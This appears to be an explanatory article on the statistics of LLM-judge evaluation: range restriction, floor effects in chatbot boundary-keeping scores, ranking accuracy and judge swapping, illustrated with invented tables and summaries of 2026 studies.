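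Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored each of the chatbot's turns on several signals of this behaviour. A turn scores 0 if the chatbot keeps a boundary, 1 if it is neutral, 2 if it mildly encourages the user and 3 if it actively does so. No people rated the conversations, so the study can't show which judge is closer to human opinion, but it does test the statistic researchers commonly use to compare judges with people.

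Across all 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. When Singh and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each chatbot, it averaged only 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5 nano to 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash.

They attribute this to range restriction. A correlation, like alpha and kappa, falls when the things being rated differ less. If two judges have independent noise with the same variance N, and the conversations' true scores have variance V, the correlation between their ratings equals the consistency coefficient, V / (V + N).

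As an invented example, suppose N is 0.04. If V is 0.16 across all chatbots, the correlation is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80. If V is 0.035 among the conversations of a single chatbot, the correlation is 0.035/0.075 = 0.47. The correlation can therefore fall this far without the judges becoming any noisier. In the study, the chatbots whose scores varied most also had the highest correlations. The judges' scores were closest together for the two Claude chatbots, differing by 0.56 points on average, but the correlations were below 0.3 because nearly all the scores were low.

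The 0.80 correlation is relevant to ranking the chatbots, while the lower ones apply to whether pressure changes one chatbot's behaviour. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how relying on the wrong kind of correlation can mislead. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer it scored highest for each prompt gained only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. GPT-5 also gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time, so the choice between them was random.

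A flatmate service could make the same mistake. Its judge might agree well with people overall because some flatmates are easier to live with than others. To recommend someone to Mara, the service needs to know how well the judge agrees with people about the candidates for her flat.

A correlation can be low for reasons other than range restriction. Bodhwani and colleagues use range restriction to explain why their judge ranked agents less accurately on airline tasks (a correlation of 0.80) than on retail tasks (0.95). But the agents' success rates were almost as spread out on the airline tasks, and only the judge's scores were bunched together. Bunching alone doesn't change the order of the scores, so the lower correlation suggests that the judge was less able to detect real differences between agents on the airline tasks.

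### Why rank correlation misses a floor effect

Singh and colleagues planned 24 comparisons before collecting the data. For each of the eight chatbots, they tested whether each kind of pressure raised the matching score above the control condition. The increase was significant in 22 comparisons with Claude as the judge and in 12 with GPT as the judge. The two judges' results differed on ten comparisons, and in seven the effects had opposite signs.

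The main cause was how often each judge gave a score of 0. The Claude judge gave it to 52.4% of turns and the GPT judge to only 8.9%, usually choosing 1 instead. The average score in the control condition was therefore 0.29 with the Claude judge and 1.21 with the GPT judge. Singh and colleagues call this a floor effect. Because the GPT judge rarely scored below 1, ordinary conversations already started near 1, and scores rose less under pressure.

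The invented scores below show why a rank correlation can't reveal this. Three judges rate two chatbots, P and Q, with and without pressure from the user.

| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, no pressure | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| P, pressure | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Q, no pressure | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Q, pressure | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Effect of pressure on P | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
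| Effect of pressure on Q | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Rank correlation with the first judge | – | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The second judge puts the four conditions in the same order as the first, so the rank correlation is perfect. But the effect on P is only a quarter as large, and a study with some noise could easily miss it. For the third judge, the effect on P is negative even though the correlation is still 0.8. A constant offset in a judge's ratings would not change the effect, because it cancels when we subtract the control condition.

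Singh and colleagues suspect a clause in their rubric, which says that ordinary empathy towards a distressed user deserves a 1 and not a 0 on three of the seven signals. The GPT judge may have applied this clause to all seven. The scale may also be responsible. When a student asks for help with homework, the chatbot has no boundary to keep, so a neutral 1 is a reasonable score. If the same chatbot later turns down a declaration of love, it earns a 0, so its score falls under pressure. This would fit the GPT judge's results for the two Claude chatbots, which were negative for all three kinds of pressure. Singh and colleagues did not test either explanation.

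The two judges' scores put the eight chatbots in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98). The highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest with the Claude judge and 2.4 times the lowest with the GPT judge. These ratios are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. Adding 0.47 points to every score from the Claude judge would lower its ratio to 2.4 without changing the difference between any two chatbots' scores.

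Singh and colleagues found the disagreement by repeating every planned test with the second judge's scores. Counting how often each judge used each score would have given an early warning. Deciding which judge is right would take human ratings of both control and pressured conversations, and a comparison of the size of the effect as well as the order.

Comparing a judge's ratings with people's can miss the same kind of error. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater scored program code before and after a language model made it more readable. Their rankings correlated at 0.77, but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. The study had one human rater and 20 pairs, so it can't establish whose estimate was better.

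*LLM Judges as Raters* gives a larger example from essay scoring. On one set of essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Random error in the human scores exaggerates these gaps, because some of the highest scores were partly due to luck. But if judges compress the scale in this way, they will understate the difference between a good system and a bad one even when they rank the two correctly.

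### When is a coarse ranking enough?

For many purposes, a judge only has to get the broad order right. Bodhwani and colleagues found that their judge scored every working version of the damaged agent above every broken one. The accuracy of its ranking of the 25 agents also barely changed when GPT-5.4 played the simulated customer (0.93) instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.94). A developer can reasonably use such a judge to discard bad candidates and run the more expensive checks only on the rest.

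Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers worry too much about judges' mistakes on close pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If two items are equally strong, each should win half the time, so a judge that gives different verdicts on them does not harm the ranking. If the strengths differ by 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker one is a serious error. The usual measures of consistency count both equally.

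Brocai and Becker had six small models compare school texts in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. In one collection, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text both times in 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' final rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the systems being compared are nearly equal, as they are for the developer in the Amazon study.

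Even a broad ranking depends on the choice of judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The answers came from nine AI systems, which gives 36 pairs of systems to rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered only two of these pairs differently from the human votes, while GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. The votes record what people preferred, so this difference doesn't show that Luna's verdicts were less correct.

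Having a second judge confirm a result did not reliably solve the problem. Haiku and Flash-Lite picked the same winner in all 23 pairs where people had a clear preference, and they were right in 22, as often as either was alone. Haiku and Luna both found a clear winner and agreed on it in only eight of the 23 pairs, and they were right in seven. Requiring Luna's agreement therefore left undecided 15 pairs that Haiku alone had judged correctly. Without the human votes, a researcher would not have known whether to trust Haiku or Luna.
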